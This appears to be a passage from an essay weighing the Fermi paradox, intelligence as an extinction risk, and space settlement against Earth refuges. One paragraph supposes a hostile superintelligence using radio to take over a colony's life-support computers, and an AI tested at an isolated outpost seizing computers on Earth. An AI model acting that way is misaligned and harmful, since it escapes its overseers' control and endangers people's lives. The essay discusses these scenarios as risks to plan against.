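Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the silence needs no special explanation. They point out that a disaster could account for it only by destroying nearly every civilisation. At Garrett's optimistic rate of one new civilisation per century, the galaxy would have produced about 100 million of them in ten billion years. If 99% had destroyed themselves, a million would have survived.

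"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" argues that the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations comes from using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. In its simplified example, the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. With the middle value of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and an empty one would be practically impossible. But if each factor can take any value in its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low factors can make the product tiny.

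Sandberg and his co-authors then gave the real factors ranges that reflect current scientific knowledge. The range for the origin of life was by far the widest. The average result was 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, yet there was a 52% chance that we are alone in it. Taking the silence into account raised that chance to somewhere between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations they used.

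Sandberg and colleagues conclude that our failure to detect alien civilisations is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. Taking it into account greatly lowered their estimate of how often life begins but hardly changed their estimate of how long civilisations last. The median lifetime was a million years beforehand and never fell below 450,000 years afterwards.

This conclusion depends on how little anyone knows about the origin of life. If scientists found that life had also begun independently on Mars, many of the proposed early filters would become less plausible, and a filter in our future more likely. Until then, the silence does little to support Garrett's fear, though his claim that superintelligence will arrive before settlement doesn't depend on the silence.

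### Is intelligence itself the danger?

David Klotz, of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, approaches the question through biology in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026). He thinks the danger comes from general intelligence itself, the flexible ability to solve many kinds of problems, whereas many writers on AI risk fear a machine with the wrong goals. The knowledge that cures a disease can also help someone create one, and a mind that can transform its surroundings may not be able to predict the results. Good goals would not remove either problem, so he thinks even a well-aligned AI could add to the danger.

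Klotz compares humans with lineages that have lasted much longer, such as horseshoe crabs, which have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. In only 300,000 years, humans have developed several ways to destroy themselves, most of them in the past century. Intelligence also doesn't seem to have helped animals survive mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water.

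The comparison is unfair in some ways. It sets a group of species, the horseshoe crabs, against a single species, *Homo sapiens*, and our own ancestors survived the same mass extinctions. Klotz also chose some of the most durable lineages. If a million lineages each had a one in 100,000 chance of lasting 400 million years, about ten would last that long. Klotz acknowledges this survivorship bias.

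He also claims that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species using it. But cyanobacteria, one of his own examples of durability, survived, though not through foresight, after they filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life that existed then and may have helped cause a severe ice age.

Humanity is the only species we know of with advanced technology, and it has not died out. Its 81 years with nuclear weapons are too short to show how likely it is to destroy itself, let alone how other intelligent species would fare.

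Klotz's best evidence is that humans took some 10,000 years to get from farming to nuclear weapons, and have not yet found a reliable way to prevent nuclear war. This supports the fourth step of the amplification argument, that defences and restraint will not keep up, but it is a single example. He accepts that only an intelligent species could deliberately deflect an asteroid.

One finding he cites supports settling other planets. In past mass extinctions, the most consistent predictor of a group's survival was how widely it had spread. Spreading across one planet may help less against a danger that can cover all of it.

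### What distance can and cannot stop

Garrett hopes that people on several planets could learn from a disaster on one of them and test advanced AI at isolated outposts. How much safer this would make a civilisation depends on whether its settlements face separate dangers.

Suppose each planet has a 10% chance per century of a local catastrophe, and there is a 2% chance of one that reaches every planet. A civilisation with one planet has an 11.8% chance of losing everything. With three planets the chance falls to 2.1%, and with ten it is still about 2%, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from catastrophes that distance does not stop. These figures assume that each settlement can survive alone. If a base on Mars depended on Earth for medicines or computer chips, it might last only a few years longer than Earth's cities.

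Distance works well against disease, because an infection would usually become apparent during a journey of several months. It also helps against lethal waste heat on Earth, and against nuclear war unless the settlement is a target.

A space colony is much less useful against a hostile superintelligence. A reader of the Centauri Dreams article commented that such an AI could reach a colony before people did, since it would not be subject to human limits on acceleration. It might not even need a ship, because radio signals take at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars and the AI could use them to try to take over the computers that supply the settlers' air. An AI being tested at a remote outpost could try to take over computers on Earth in the same way, unless the outpost sent nothing back.

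More settlements could increase this danger. If each had a 1% chance per century of creating an AI that destroyed all the others, ten independent settlements would together have a 9.6% chance per century. An agreement on AI would also be harder to enforce across several planets, because inspectors might need months to arrive.

Settlements might also fight each other. The ten-kilogram probe in Ivliev's example carries as much energy as about 11,000 tonnes of TNT, not far short of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody can yet build a probe that fast, but a settlement that could push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. If a settlement's industry grew much faster than Earth's, the commitment problem would give Earth a reason to attack early. But a missile that took months to arrive would give leaders far more than ten minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

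### Refuges on Earth

A cheaper way to protect some people is to build a refuge underground, on a remote island or under the sea. Some burrowing and aquatic animals survived the asteroid, which suggests this could work. The builders could use existing technology, and after most disasters the inhabitants would come out to breathable air and soil that could grow food. Even after a nuclear war, most of the Earth would be easier to live on than Mars.

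| Danger | Self-sufficient settlement on another planet | Refuge on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Strong protection | Strong if people are already sealed inside |
| Nuclear war | Strong unless it is a target | Good with several years of food |
| Lethal waste heat | Strong | Temporary |
| Hostile superintelligence | Weak | Weak |
| War between planets | Makes such a war possible | Some protection |

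Suppose a civilisation-ending catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening each century, and refuges on Earth would let civilisation recover from nine in ten such catastrophes. The risk of permanent collapse would then be 1% per century, and a settlement on Mars could remove at most that 1%. Nobody knows whether refuges would work that well, because there might be too few survivors to rebuild. People would also need to live in the refuges in shifts, because a slow-spreading disease could infect everyone before anyone knew to seal them.

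Refuges therefore look like a better first investment than settlements for protecting against war and disease. Settlements are better if the Earth becomes permanently uninhabitable, but that would take far longer to happen.

### Would fast minds make settlement quicker?

Garrett notes that AI is likely to be a key tool for settling other planets, so the technology that creates the danger might also bring protection sooner. Ivliev estimates, without much confidence, that machines could run self-sustaining industry away from Earth in 50 to 200 years. No existing system can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth.

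In June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite that would carry about 120 kilowatts of computing equipment. It planned to seek permission to launch up to a million of them, which would total about 120 gigawatts. Ivliev stresses that such plans are ambitions and that the engineering remains unproven. Even if the plans succeeded, the satellites would depend on Earth for chips and replacements, so they would not protect anyone from a disaster there.

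Rapid growth in orbit could also close the route to other planets. *Beware general visible prey* (Hanson, 2015) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who observed that a filter might prevent settlement without killing anyone. His example was Kessler syndrome, in which too much debris in low orbit blocks access to space. Fast minds could help satellites avoid collisions, but they would also make it easier to launch more satellites.

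Machines would probably settle space well before people could live there independently. They need no food or air, and they can lie dormant for years. An upload might travel as a radio signal to a computer that machines had already built. Human settlement would still involve some slow steps. For example, doctors can't find out whether children grow up healthy in low gravity without waiting for them to grow up. If a century-long project included 30 years of such waiting, and fast minds made everything else ten times quicker, it would still take 37 years. Superintelligence might arrive long before the settlement was ready.

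Governments could try to delay superintelligence until a settlement beyond Earth was self-sustaining. But if other dangers, such as nuclear war, carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, waiting 50 to 200 years would carry a 5% to 18% risk. Even then, the settlement might offer little protection against superintelligence.
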